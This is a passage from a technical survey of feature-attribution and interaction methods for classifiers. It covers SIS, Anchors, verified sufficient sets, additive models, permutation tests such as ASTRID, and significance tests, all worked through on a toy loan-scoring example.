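1. Start with all features. Try removing each one, and remove the one whose loss leaves the output highest.
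2. Repeat until no features are left, and record the order.
3. Put features back, starting with the last one removed, until the output reaches τ. These features form the first set.
4. Remove that set from the input and search again among the other features. Stop when they can no longer reach τ together.

With zeros as the replacement values, the search on the loan applicant removes the savings first (leaving 6 points), then the home (leaving 4), and then the job and the credit history. Putting the last two back restores 4 points, so the first set is the job and the credit history. The home and savings together reach only 2.5 points, so the search stops.

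Adding features one at a time, starting from none, would not find the smallest set here. The home is the best single feature and the savings are the best addition to it, but together they don't reach the threshold. The search would then have to add both the job and the credit history, returning all four features. Carter and colleagues chose backward removal because it tests each feature while the features it interacts with are still present.

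Backward removal does not always find the smallest set. Suppose the lender's score were the larger of 3c and 4ab. An applicant with all the features would score 4, and removing the home would not change the score. The search would therefore drop the home early and return the job and the credit history, even though the home alone would have been enough. The second round finds the home, which is a reason to report all the sets rather than only the first.

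Carter and colleagues prove that removing any one feature from a set makes it insufficient, and that removing all the sets together lowers the output below τ. The search takes many queries because each removal requires a test of every remaining feature. An image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 307,720 queries for the first set. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes a faster version for large photographs that removes several pixels at a time but needs access to the model's gradients to do so. Its sets are still sufficient but may be larger.

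SIS gives no explanation when the average input already gets the same decision, because the empty set of features is then sufficient. If a lender's model refuses the average applicant, SIS can explain approvals but not refusals unless the user replaces the average with a different reference input.

Carter and colleagues compared SIS on beer reviews with word rankings from LIME, integrated gradients and the removal of one word at a time. When they kept only as many top-ranked words as SIS had selected, those words often didn't preserve the prediction. Adding words until each set was sufficient made the sets much larger. The sentences that human annotators had marked as relevant often weren't sufficient either, so an explanation that looks right to people may not reflect what the model relies on.

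The sets can also reveal differences between models that perform equally well. Carter and colleagues trained two kinds of network on handwritten digits. When confidently classifying a digit as a 4, one relied on short, connected strokes and the other on pixels spread across the digit. A set that was sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other.

### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the single reference with random samples. An anchor is a rule, such as "the words 'not' and 'bad' are present", that almost guarantees the prediction. Its precision is the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same prediction as the original. Its coverage is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule.

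If each loan feature is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the rules for an approved applicant compare as follows.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Home | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Job | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Job and home | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Job and credit history | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The search starts with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. This works here, unlike in the SIS example, because half of the random samples include a credit history, so the benefit of the job shows up before the rule includes a credit history.

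Estimating every rule's precision accurately would take too many queries, so the algorithm treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in few plays. It keeps sampling from the rule with the highest average precision so far and from the rival with the highest plausible precision, until their estimates are far enough apart. It carries the ten best rules forward at each length. With the settings in the paper, a rule passes if its precision is at least 0.95 with 95% confidence. Among the rules that pass, the algorithm returns the one with the highest coverage.

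Precision depends on where the samples come from. An earlier example assumed that 80% of all applicants have a credit history, but 95% of those with a job, a home and savings do. If the samples are real applicants who satisfy the rule, "job, home and savings" has a precision of 0.95 and just qualifies as an anchor, although it omits a feature the loan depends on. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features in the rule and take the other features from a random record, so the same rule has a precision of 0.80 and does not qualify.

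Twenty-six students took part in a test of whether anchors help people predict a model's behaviour. They saw either LIME explanations or anchors, then predicted the model's output for new inputs or answered "I don't know". In the table, the first figure is the share of their predictions that were right, and the second is the share of cases in which they made a prediction.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
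|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% / 80% | 68% / 89% | 100% / 43% |
| Rearrest | 83% / 64% | 98% / 55% | 98% / 25% |
| Questions about image 1 | 62% / 40% | 58% / 72% | 93% / 32% |
| Questions about image 2 | 68% / 31% | 76% / 54% | 99% / 27% |

Anchors made the students more cautious about predicting. After one explanation on the income task, students with LIME were right in roughly 61% of all cases and wrong in 28%, while students with anchors were right in 43% and never wrong. After two explanations, students with anchors were more accurate on the rearrest task, with 96% of the predictions they made correct versus 73% for LIME, but students with LIME were slightly more accurate on income, at 90% versus 87%.

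A single anchor often applies to few inputs. In simulations with three datasets and three kinds of model, average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. Anchors also become long near the decision boundary. When a model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had to include nine of his twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more informative in such cases.

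### Proof instead of sampling

An anchor with a precision of 0.95 still allows exceptions, and samples may miss them. To rule them out, researchers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region changes a network's prediction. For continuous features, the region usually contains all inputs within a distance ε of the original. "Every allowed completion" then covers only small changes to the free features, not every value they could take.

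*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) checked the sets from Anchors and SIS this way on 100 images from each of three datasets.

| Sets that were provably sufficient | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |

Neither method guarantees that its sets will pass this test. Image classifiers are known to change their predictions after tiny, carefully chosen changes to the pixels, and random sampling or replacing pixels with averages will rarely produce those changes. The low figures show that these sets don't protect against such changes, but the sets may still meet the methods' own standards.

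The basic way to build a provably sufficient set is short:

1. Start with all features, which are trivially sufficient.
2. Take the next feature and ask the verifier whether the set is still sufficient without it.
3. If so, remove the feature. If not, keep it.
4. Repeat for every feature.

The result is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it is sufficient, but a smaller sufficient set that includes other features may exist. If the lender's score is the larger of 3c and 4ab, the result depends on the order of removal. Trying to remove the home first leaves the job and the credit history, while trying to remove the job first leaves only the home. Both sets are subset-minimal, but the first is twice as large as the second.

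Finding the smallest set is much harder. There are 2ⁿ sets of n features, and checking even one with the verifier is NP-hard for a neural network, so no known method does all such checks quickly. Deciding whether there is a small set for which all completions preserve the prediction is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general networks, a level of difficulty above NP. Under standard assumptions, a method would need exponentially many verifier calls in the worst case, even if each call were instant.

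### Shrinking the network

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation needed to check whether a set of features is sufficient by running the check on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and track the resulting error, so the smaller network returns a range for each class that is guaranteed to contain the original network's output for that class. If the lowest value for the predicted class is above the highest value for every other class, the set is sufficient for the original network too.

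If the ranges overlap, the answer is unclear, so the algorithm takes an input that might change the small network's prediction and runs it through the original network. If the original's prediction changes, the feature has to stay in the set. Otherwise the merging caused the problem, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

A simplified example in the paper has three features and two classes. When only the third feature is fixed, the smallest network's output ranges from 17 to 59 for the predicted class and from 4 to 28 for the other. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the third feature is sufficient. After one split, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap, so the third feature is sufficient by itself.

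The method ends with the same set as the basic procedure but takes less time. It reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for CIFAR-10, and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds, the sets for digits contained 204 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the basic procedure. Sets of 204 pixels are proven to fix the prediction, but they are hardly sparse.

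### Additive networks without interactions

For some networks, finding the smallest set is feasible. A neural additive model (NAM) passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_n(x_n)

The prediction is positive if the sum is at least zero. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use the fact that each free feature i can lower the sum by at most Δ_i within the allowed range, regardless of the other features. A set is sufficient exactly when the Δ values of the features outside it add up to at most f(x). Freeing the features with the smallest Δ first frees as many as possible.

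The linear surrogate that KernelSHAP fits to the loan model, 2a + 2b + 2c + 0.5d, has this form. The applicant scores 6.5, which is 3.5 above the threshold. Freeing the savings and one other feature can lower the score by at most 2.5, which keeps it above the threshold, but freeing a third feature could take it below. Any two of the job, the credit history and the home therefore form a smallest sufficient set for the surrogate, while the actual model has only one such set.

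Computing each Δ exactly is difficult when f_i is a neural network, so the algorithm uses the verifier to repeatedly halve the range in which each Δ can lie, until the ranges no longer overlap and the order is clear. It then finds the cut-off by binary search, which takes about log₂ n further queries. Sorting takes longer if two features are almost tied, but the total number of queries grows at most linearly with the size of the model's description.

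On breast cancer data, the smallest sets had 4.0 features on average, compared with over 16 for the basic procedure, and the new method found them in 36 seconds instead of more than 600. On home-equity loans, the smallest sets had 5.6 features, compared with 9.5 or 15.6, depending on the order in which the basic procedure tried the features. The new method was slower on this data, taking 318 seconds compared with 250 or 146.

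Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced values. This produced shorter sets in a few seconds, but only 31% of them were provably sufficient on one credit dataset and 25% on the other. Even for functions of a single feature, 1,000 samples often missed the relevant extreme value.

### Adding interactions

A NAM without interactions can't represent the loan model, because its term 4ab depends on two features jointly. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study NAMs whose components may take several features. The order of such a model is the largest number of features in one component, so the loan model has order 2.

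Their main theorem states that finding the smallest sufficient set is again Σ₂ᴾ-hard, even if the order stays below a fixed constant. The proof as written has a gap because it starts from logical formulas in which one term of limited length contains every variable, which also limits the number of variables.

The theorem still holds and can be proved with a different construction. Each yes/no question is represented by a pair of features that both equal 1, with a large penalty subtracted if both become 0. A sufficient set with no more features than there are pairs must then contain exactly one feature from each pair, so choosing the set answers every question. Components with three features can check whether a logical condition holds for all values of the remaining features. Deciding whether any answers make the condition hold for all those values is a standard Σ₂ᴾ-hard problem.

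Refaeli and colleagues found two ways around this result. One is to require a stricter property, strong sufficiency, which allows a free feature to take different values in different components. Their example has three yes/no features with the values (1, 0, 1), and the score is f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃). The set {x₁, x₃} leaves only x₂ free.

| x₂ in f₁₂ | x₂ in f₂₃ | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
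| 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Only the first two rows can happen, because x₂ has one value at a time. Both have positive scores, so the set is sufficient. It is not strongly sufficient, because the third row has a negative score. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, but the smallest strongly sufficient set may contain more features than sufficiency requires.

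Under the stricter property, the components' worst losses add up again, as in a NAM without interactions. An optimisation program can then search for the smallest set whose total loss stays within the margin. It runs once with optimistic estimates of the losses and once with pessimistic ones. If both runs give the same size, the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier tightens the estimates and the program runs again. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the size of the model's description.

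The other way around the theorem is to use models in which few features interact. The algorithm merges components that share features until no two groups overlap. Strong and ordinary sufficiency are then the same, so the result is the smallest sufficient set. The method is practical as long as every group is small.

In the loan model, the job and the credit history form one group, and the home and the savings are each a group of their own. The applicant's margin is 3.5 points. Letting the home and the savings vary together can reduce it by at most 2.5 points, while letting either the job or the credit history vary can reduce it by 4. The smallest sufficient set is therefore the job and the credit history. The same calculation shows that the smallest flipping sets are the job alone and the credit history alone, since changing either can exceed the margin. Strong sufficiency doesn't provide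 a similar shortcut for finding flipping sets, because an apparent flip may require a feature to have two values at once.

### Sizes, times and accuracies

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine tabular datasets, with ε = 0.1. The next table shows the results for models of order 2 with small groups. "Greedy" is the basic remove-and-verify procedure, which they ran with features in a fixed order and in an order based on sensitivity. Sizes are averages, given as percentages of all features.

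| Dataset (features) | Model accuracy | Smallest set | Greedy sets, fixed / sensitivity | Time, smallest set | Greedy times, fixed / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (14) | 86.5% | 19.5% | 25.7% / 23.7% | 867 s | 1,070 s / 1,090 s |
| Bike sharing (12) | 91.6% | 23.5% | 29.1% / 32.7% | 243 s | 582 s / 2,216 s |
| Breast cancer (30) | 98.3% | 1.6% | 2.4% / 1.7% | 46 s | 172 s / 166 s |
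| California housing (8) | 87.8% | 15.7% | 16.9% / 15.8% | 50 s | 10 s / 10 s |
| COMPAS (13) | 68.0% | 19.7% | 31.5% / 23.7% | 40 s | 1,334 s / 168 s |
| Diabetes (8) | 72.7% | 8.8% | 11.6% / 9.7% | 69 s | 79 s / 59 s |
| German Credit (20) | 72.5% | 31.3% | 66.3% / 54.8% | 216 s | 3,064 s / 1,620 s |
| Heart disease (13) | 85.2% | 18.9% | 24.5% / 24.9% | 183 s | 921 s / 1,445 s |
| Home-equity loans (22) | 74.1% | 21.1% | 55.2% / 62.3% | 710 s | 2,991 s / 3,216 s |

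The sets were much smaller for German Credit and home-equity loans but only slightly smaller for datasets where the greedy sets were already short. For models with components for all pairs of features, strong sufficiency gave smaller sets than both greedy versions on only four of the nine datasets, although it was faster on eight. The stricter property added little to the size of the sets on the two datasets with eight features, where Refaeli and colleagues could check it with an exhaustive search. The search found sets averaging 0.62 and 1.26 features, compared with 0.82 and 1.57 for strong sufficiency.

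Interactions improved accuracy less than the paper's description of "much higher accuracy" suggests.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Average set size | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | No interactions | 86.2% | 1.22 | 6 s |
| | All pairs | 88.9% | 1.57 | 72 s |
| | Small groups | 87.8% | 1.26 | 50 s |
| COMPAS | No interactions | 66.5% | 3.69 | 4 s |
| | All pairs | 67.4% | 6.58 | 26 s |
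| | Small groups | 68.0% | 2.56 | 40 s |
| Heart disease | No interactions | 85.2% | 2.85 | 1 s |
| | All pairs | 85.2% | 3.79 | 131 s |
| | Small groups | 85.2% | 2.46 | 183 s |

Higher orders soon become impractical. On the bike-sharing data, accuracy rose from 91.6% at order 2 to 93.0% at order 4, but only 32% of the order-4 searches produced a usable explanation within an hour.

The sizes also depend on how far the free features are allowed to vary. On the heart-disease data, strongly sufficient sets contained 29% of the features when ε was 0.1. They contained 61%, or about eight of the thirteen, when the continuous features could take any value in the range of the training data. A short proven explanation may therefore hold only for patients almost identical to the one it describes.

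To apply the method to an ordinary neural network, one must first replace the network with an additive model. Refaeli and colleagues detected the main interactions in two trained networks and used them to build additive models with groups of at most four features. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% on heart disease. The search finished for every patient, but its proofs apply only to the additive models. The original networks may make different predictions, or the same predictions for different reasons.

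## Testing which attributes and groups of attributes a classifier needs

A statistical test gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, but it works with any classifier, including those too large for a verifier. Many tests shuffle the values of some features across records and measure how much worse the classifier performs. If shuffling a feature makes no difference beyond chance, the test gives no evidence that the classifier needs it. The data-mining papers that introduced several of these tests call features "attributes".

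### Shuffling within classes

Shuffling a column across all records breaks its links to both the class and the other features. If the records are the 16 possible loan applicants and the class is the model's decision, shuffling the job column across all of them changes a quarter of the decisions on average. This shows that the model uses the job, but not whether it combines the job with another feature.

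Shuffling values within each class tests for combinations of attributes. Applicants then swap job values only with others who received the same decision. All four approved applicants have both a job and a credit history, so shuffling changes nothing for them. Of the 12 refused applicants, four have a job and four have a credit history, but none has both. Shuffling the two columns separately gives both to one in nine refused applicants on average, and the model would approve those applicants. Shuffling the two columns together as a block changes no decisions.

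*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) uses within-class shuffling to test whether a classifier exploits dependence between features. The test gives one yes-or-no answer for the whole dataset and does not identify which features belong together.

### GoldenEye: groups in a trained classifier

*A Peek into the Black Box* (Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoldenEye, which searches for those groups. GoldenEye leaves the trained classifier unchanged and measures fidelity as the share of records that keep their predicted class after the shuffle.

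1. Shuffle every feature separately within classes. The resulting fidelity is the baseline.
2. Put all features in one group and split off the feature whose separation lowers fidelity least. Repeat until fidelity falls to the baseline. The features that were still together before that last split form a group.
3. Store the group and repeat the search with the remaining features.
4. Shuffle each ungrouped feature across all classes, and drop it if fidelity holds up.

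For the loan model, splitting off the savings and the home does not lower fidelity, but separating the job from the credit history lowers it to the baseline of 0.92. GoldenEye therefore groups the job with the credit history and drops the other two features.

The baseline is a rough cut-off. *Model interpretability and deep learning* (Papapetrou, 2019) gives an example with 16 records in which the class is 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1, or if C is 1. C affects the class only when A and B are equal, so separating it from them lowers fidelity from 1 to 0.92. This is still above the baseline of 0.75, so GoldenEye reports C as separate from A and B.

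Fidelity also doesn't capture changes in the classifier's probabilities that leave the predicted class the same. A later version, GoldenEye++, measures the correlation between the probabilities before and after the shuffle. A similar measure, applied to the loan model's score instead of its decision, would detect the effects of the home and the savings.

Both versions run the trained classifier on shuffled records, some of which may be unlike anything in its training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows with simple examples that this can make importance measures misleading. Shuffling within classes and keeping the values of each group of attributes together rule out some impossible records, but not all.

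### ASTRID: groups that a classifier can learn from

ASTRID, by two of the GoldenEye researchers and a new co-author, trains new classifiers on the shuffled data and tests them on unshuffled records. It therefore finds combinations of attributes that exist in the data and that a classifier of the chosen type needs to learn in order to predict well, whereas GoldenEye finds combinations that a given classifier uses, even if it learned them from noise.

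Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2016), in *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions*, define a grouping 𝒮 as a division of the features into sets that do not overlap. The hypothesis to test is that, within each class, features in different groups are independent of each other:

P(X | C) = Π P(X_S | C), with one factor for each group S in 𝒮

where X is a record and C its class. If the hypothesis is true, shuffling the groups separately within each class produces datasets that are just as probable as the original one. A classifier trained on shuffled data should then do as well as one trained on the original data, apart from chance. With R shuffled datasets,

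p = (1 + number of shuffled datasets with accuracy at least as high as the original) / (1 + R)

A p-value below 0.05 means the grouping separated features that the classifier needed together. The workshop version, *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets* (Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen, 2017), instead reports the interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the accuracies on shuffled data. The grouping is valid if the upper end of this interval is at least the original accuracy.

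Among the valid groupings, ASTRID looks for the finest, the one with the most groups. Eighteen features allow about 682 billion groupings, so it uses a greedy search:

1. Start with all features in one group. Split off the feature whose separation costs the least accuracy, and repeat until none are left. Record the order.
2. Cut the ordered list in two at each possible place, and measure the accuracy for each cut.
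3. To form k groups, use the k − 1 cuts with the highest accuracy.
4. Test the resulting grouping for every k, and keep the one with the largest k that passes.

Each accuracy in the search is an average over 100 shuffled datasets. With 18 features, the search trains almost 19,000 classifiers. The search finds the most accurate grouping of each size if breaking up a true group always lowers accuracy. Henelius and colleagues acknowledge that this condition does not hold exactly, but say it seems to hold well in practice.

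### Results on synthetic and real data

The synthetic test set has 1,000 records, split equally between two classes. Features 1 and 2 are informative only together, feature 3 is informative alone, and feature 4 is noise, so the correct grouping is {1, 2}, {3}, {4}. The table shows the average accuracy of three types of classifier as the search splits the features further. A support vector machine (SVM) separates classes with a boundary that can be curved. Naive Bayes treats all features as independent within each class.

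| Number of groups | SVM | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original data) | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.902 | 0.756 |
| 3 (correct grouping) | 0.899 | 0.905 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.720 | 0.756 |

For the SVM and the random forest, separating features 1 and 2 gave a p-value of 0.004. This is the lowest value possible with 250 shuffled datasets, and it means none of the 250 classifiers matched the original accuracy. ASTRID therefore stopped at the correct three groups.

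The workshop paper also covers ten datasets from the public UCI repository, with 250 shuffled datasets for each interval. "Groups / largest" gives the number of groups in the chosen grouping and the number of features in its largest group.

| Dataset (features) | SVM: groups / largest | SVM: original accuracy | SVM: interval after shuffling | Random forest: groups / largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
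| Balance scale (4) | 3 / 2 | 0.891 | 0.821–0.897 | 3 / 2 |
| Diabetes (8) | 8 / 1 | 0.714 | 0.688–0.740 | 8 / 1 |
| Vowels (13) | 3 / 11 | 0.806 | 0.760–0.806 | 3 / 11 |
| Credit approval (15) | 12 / 4 | 0.871 | 0.847–0.871 | 15 / 1 |
| Votes (16) | 8 / 9 | 0.931 | 0.897–0.931 | 10 / 7 |
| Image segments (18) | 3 / 16 | 0.948 | 0.936–0.948 | 4 / 15 |
| Vehicles (18) | 3 / 15 | 0.767 | 0.719–0.781 | 3 / 13 |
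| Mushrooms (21) | 15 / 7 | 0.995 | 0.991–0.995 | 14 / 8 |
| Soybean diseases (35) | 35 / 1 | 0.844 | 0.820–0.850 | 24 / 12 |
| Chess endgames (36) | 33 / 4 | 0.917 | 0.922–0.924 | 16 / 21 |

On the diabetes data, both classifiers did as well after ASTRID had shuffled all eight features separately, so neither needed any interaction between features. The evidence is limited, because 65% of the records belong to one class and the SVM was right only 71% of the time, so it may have had little accuracy to lose.

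The voting data record yes/no positions on 16 political issues, and the classifier predicts whether each person is a Republican or a Democrat. The SVM needed nine issues together, including crime, the MX missile and aid to the Nicaraguan Contras. The other seven, such as immigration and education spending, each formed a group of their own. The original SVM classified 54 of the 58 people in the test set correctly, and the interval runs from 52 to 54. A test this small could easily miss an interaction that affects a few people.

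On the chess endgames, the SVM at its default settings needed only four of the 36 features together, while the more accurate random forest needed 21. The SVM performed slightly better after the shuffle. A fine grouping can therefore mean that the classifier failed to learn interactions that are in the data.

### How much accuracy survives the shuffle

A valid grouping does not guarantee that accuracy stays the same. It passes if at least about one in twenty of the retrained classifiers matches the original, so the average can be lower. The longer ASTRID paper gives the averages for the SVM on the credit approval data:

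| Number of groups | Average accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original data) | 0.871 | – |
| 5 | 0.867 | 0.426 |
| 10 | 0.868 | 0.510 |
| 12 | 0.856 | 0.056 |
| 13 | 0.847 | 0.024 |
| 15 | 0.847 | 0.028 |

Twelve groups is the finest grouping that passes, with an average drop of 1.5 percentage points. Separating all 15 features gives a statistically significant drop of 2.4 points, though Henelius and colleagues point out that such a drop may have little practical importance. The SVM can do without most of the dependence between features on these data, whereas it needed most of the features together on the vowel, image segment and vehicle data.

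ASTRID does not build an interpretable model. The classifiers it retrains are as hard to read as the original, and its output is only a list of groups. But a true grouping does determine the form of such a model. For two classes, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(1 | x) / P(0 | x)] = log [P(1) / P(0)] + Σ log [P(x_S | 1) / P(x_S | 0)]

with one term in the sum for each group S. Groups of one feature would give simple curves or tables that a person can read. For the voting data, however, one of the terms would still depend on nine issues at once.

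### What a valid grouping leaves open

A grouping can be wrong even if the test does not reject it. With naive Bayes, for example, the test rejects no grouping, because the classifier does not use dependence between features and so performs just as well when shuffling breaks that dependence. On the synthetic data, the test would suggest that features 1 and 2 are independent.

A wrong grouping can also pass the test with a flexible classifier. Suppose the lender has 1,600 records, 100 for each possible applicant. After ASTRID shuffles the job and the credit history separately within each class, about 133 refused applicants have both features, as do all 400 approved ones. A classifier trained on these records would still approve anyone with both, since three quarters of such records are approvals, and it would be right about every unshuffled applicant. ASTRID would put all four features in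 separate groups, although the two features depend on each other among refused applicants and GoldenEye keeps them together. A measure based on the classifier's probabilities could reveal the dependence, because the predicted chance of approval for applicants with both features falls from 100% to 75%.

The results also vary between runs because the shuffles and data splits are random. The two ASTRID papers used the same settings and several of the same datasets, but the random forest on the chess endgames has 16 groups in one paper and 12 in the other. For the vehicles, the counts are three and six. Henelius and colleagues note that groupings are not necessarily unique and depend on the size of the data and the strength of the interactions.

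A grouping describes a whole dataset, so unlike an interaction score for one input, it cannot show why the SVM classified a particular person as a Republican.

### Tests with one or two trained models

Retraining thousands of times is impractical for large models. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) tests single features in an already trained model. The basic version replaces a feature with a reference value, such as the mean for a numeric feature or the opposite answer for a yes/no feature, and measures how much the prediction error rises for each test record. A sign test then checks whether the median rise is above zero. Its p-values are exact even for small samples.

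Using the median makes the test robust to outliers, but the test can then miss features that matter for only a minority of inputs. If changing the job value alters the loan model's output only for the 30% of applicants who have a credit history, the median effect is zero and the test would not count the job as significant.

*Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) proposes LENS, a method for testing pairs of features that trains two models on separate parts of the data. For each pair, LENS sets the two features to every combination of values, averages the predictions, and subtracts each feature's own effect to get the interaction. In the loan score, the interaction between the job and the credit history is +1 if the applicant has both or neither and −1 if they have only one. LENS keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces enough of the pattern that the first one learned.

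On French motor insurance data, the strongest pair in the first model was vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. Vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of its pattern, so LENS rejected the pair. On ten standard artificial problems, LENS found 91% of the interactions large enough to matter and no false ones. DIAMOND, a method that needs a model of how the features are distributed, found 45% of those interactions. Gao and Sun count an interaction as real if the learning algorithm finds it in every sample, so LENS can accept an interaction that the algorithm wrongly assigns to a correlated pair of features.

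### Testing the features behind one prediction

Significance tests can also select features for a single prediction. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) replaces a feature, or a set of features such as an image patch, with values drawn from a model of what is plausible given all the other features. The feature or set counts as important if the original output is surprisingly high compared with the outputs after replacement. A two-sided version also detects surprisingly low outputs.

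Their Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) draws K replacements for each feature and computes

p = (1 + number of replacement outputs at least as high as the actual output) / (K + 1)

Testing many features at the 5% level would produce many false positives, so the IRT applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It sorts the N p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most αi/N, and selects the features with the i smallest p-values. This aims to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are unimportant, at or below α.

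Drawing thousands of replacements from an image or language model takes too long. The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) uses a single draw per feature and records the difference z between the actual output and the output after replacement. For an unimportant feature, z is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The OSFT looks for a threshold z* at which

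(1 + number of features with z ≤ −z*) / (number of features with z ≥ z*) ≤ α

and selects the features with z ≥ z*. If 12 features have a difference of at least 1 and one has a difference of −1 or lower, the ratio is 2/12, or 0.17. All 12 then pass at α = 0.2.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the OSFT at α = 0.2 selects either no features or at least five, so it could never explain a decision about the loan applicant, who has only four features. Burns and colleagues apply it to features pooled from many inputs, so whether a patch of one image passes also depends on the patches in the other images.

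They tested both methods on artificial data whose important features were known. One model was a neural network with 25 features. The other summed terms that take effect only when two features are both large, much like job and credit history in the loan model. The table gives results for the one-sided tests at α = 0.2. Each cell lists the false discovery rate, then the share of important features found.

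| Model and inputs | IRT | OSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Network, independent features | 13.9% / 97.9% | 21.2% / 96.2% |
| Network, correlated features | 12.9% / 71.6% | 14.2% / 61.1% |
| Paired features, independent | 0.2% / 39.3% | 0.6% / 83.6% |
| Paired features, correlated | 0.0% / 0.0% | 7.3% / 2.5% |

The false discovery rate exceeded 20% only once, and only slightly. But when features acted in pairs and the inputs were correlated, the tests found almost nothing. A short list from either test may therefore leave out most of what mattered.

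For real images and texts, the proven guarantee is much weaker. When the OSFT pools independent inputs with up to N tested features each, the bound on the false discovery rate is Nα. Burns and colleagues tested 222 hand-drawn patches on 50 photographs at α = 0.2 and selected 72. At least one photograph must have had five or more patches, so the bound is at least 100% and doesn't limit the false discovery rate. They also tested 95,518 word pieces from 1,000 film reviews, where the bound is even higher, and selected about 4%, including words such as "terrible" and "pleased". Confidence in these selections has to come from the simulations and from checking the replacements.

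### What "significant" means for one prediction

In these tests, a feature is significant only if its value is unusual given the other features and changes the output. A feature with a common value can therefore decide the prediction without being significant. In the earlier example, 95% of people with a job, a home and savings have a credit history. If the IRT draws 100 replacements for the approved applicant's credit history, about 95 leave the score at 6.5, so p is about 0.95. Credit history is then far from significant, although removing it would reverse the approval.

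If the same applicant had no credit history, the lender would refuse the loan. A test for unusually low scores would then give p = 0.06, because only about five of the 100 replacements would keep the score that low. The test comes much closer to picking out a missing credit history than an existing one, although the model depends on credit history equally in both cases. This may help someone find what is unusual about a case, but not which features the decision depends on.

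The results also depend on how realistic the replacements are. In a photograph of an airship, the OSFT selected a patch of empty sky. The image model had filled the patch with something unrealistic, and the classifier's probability for "airship" fell from 0.970 to 0.811. Replacing the airship itself lowered it to 0.052. Shifting automatically chosen patches diagonally by one pixel also changed some selections. On average, two sets of selections had 75% of their combined patches in common.

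The IRT always keeps all the other features. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) extends it to contexts where only some of them are known, and links the results to Shapley values. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, the paper's bound supports a claim of significance at the 5% level only when a feature's Shapley value is at least about 0.975. If all 16 loan applicants are equally common, the job and the credit history each have a Shapley value of 0.375 for an approval, so the bound doesn't support a claim of significance for either feature, although the approval depends on both.

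## Finding the interactions behind one prediction

An interaction score explains a single output, unlike ASTRID's groupings. It measures how much a group of features adds to that output by acting together.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for interaction scores with a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A classifier rates the sentence as positive, but hiding "never" turns the rating negative. Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, so a reader might conclude that the classifier treats "fails" as praise. One score per word cannot show that the effect of "fails" depends on whether "never" is there.

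### Interaction indices

The discrete derivative measures how much more one feature adds when another is present. For features i and j and a set T of other kept features, it is

Δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

For the loan applicant's job and credit history, with nothing else kept, this is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4. Keeping the home as well gives 6 − 2 − 2 + 2, which is also 4. For the job and the home, it is 2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 0, so those two do not interact. If the lender gave 4 points in total for having a job, a credit history, or both, the result for those two features would be 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. A negative value means the features are partly redundant.

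For a larger group S, the discrete derivative Δ_S v(T) adds and subtracts the outputs for all subsets of S in the same alternating way. Its value can change with T, so an index has to average over the possible sets T. The Shapley interaction index does this with the weights

|T|! (d − |S| − |T|)! / (d − |S| + 1)!

where d is the number of features. For a single feature, the result is its Shapley value. The index has a drawback, which is that the single scores already add up to the whole output, so any scores for pairs come on top.

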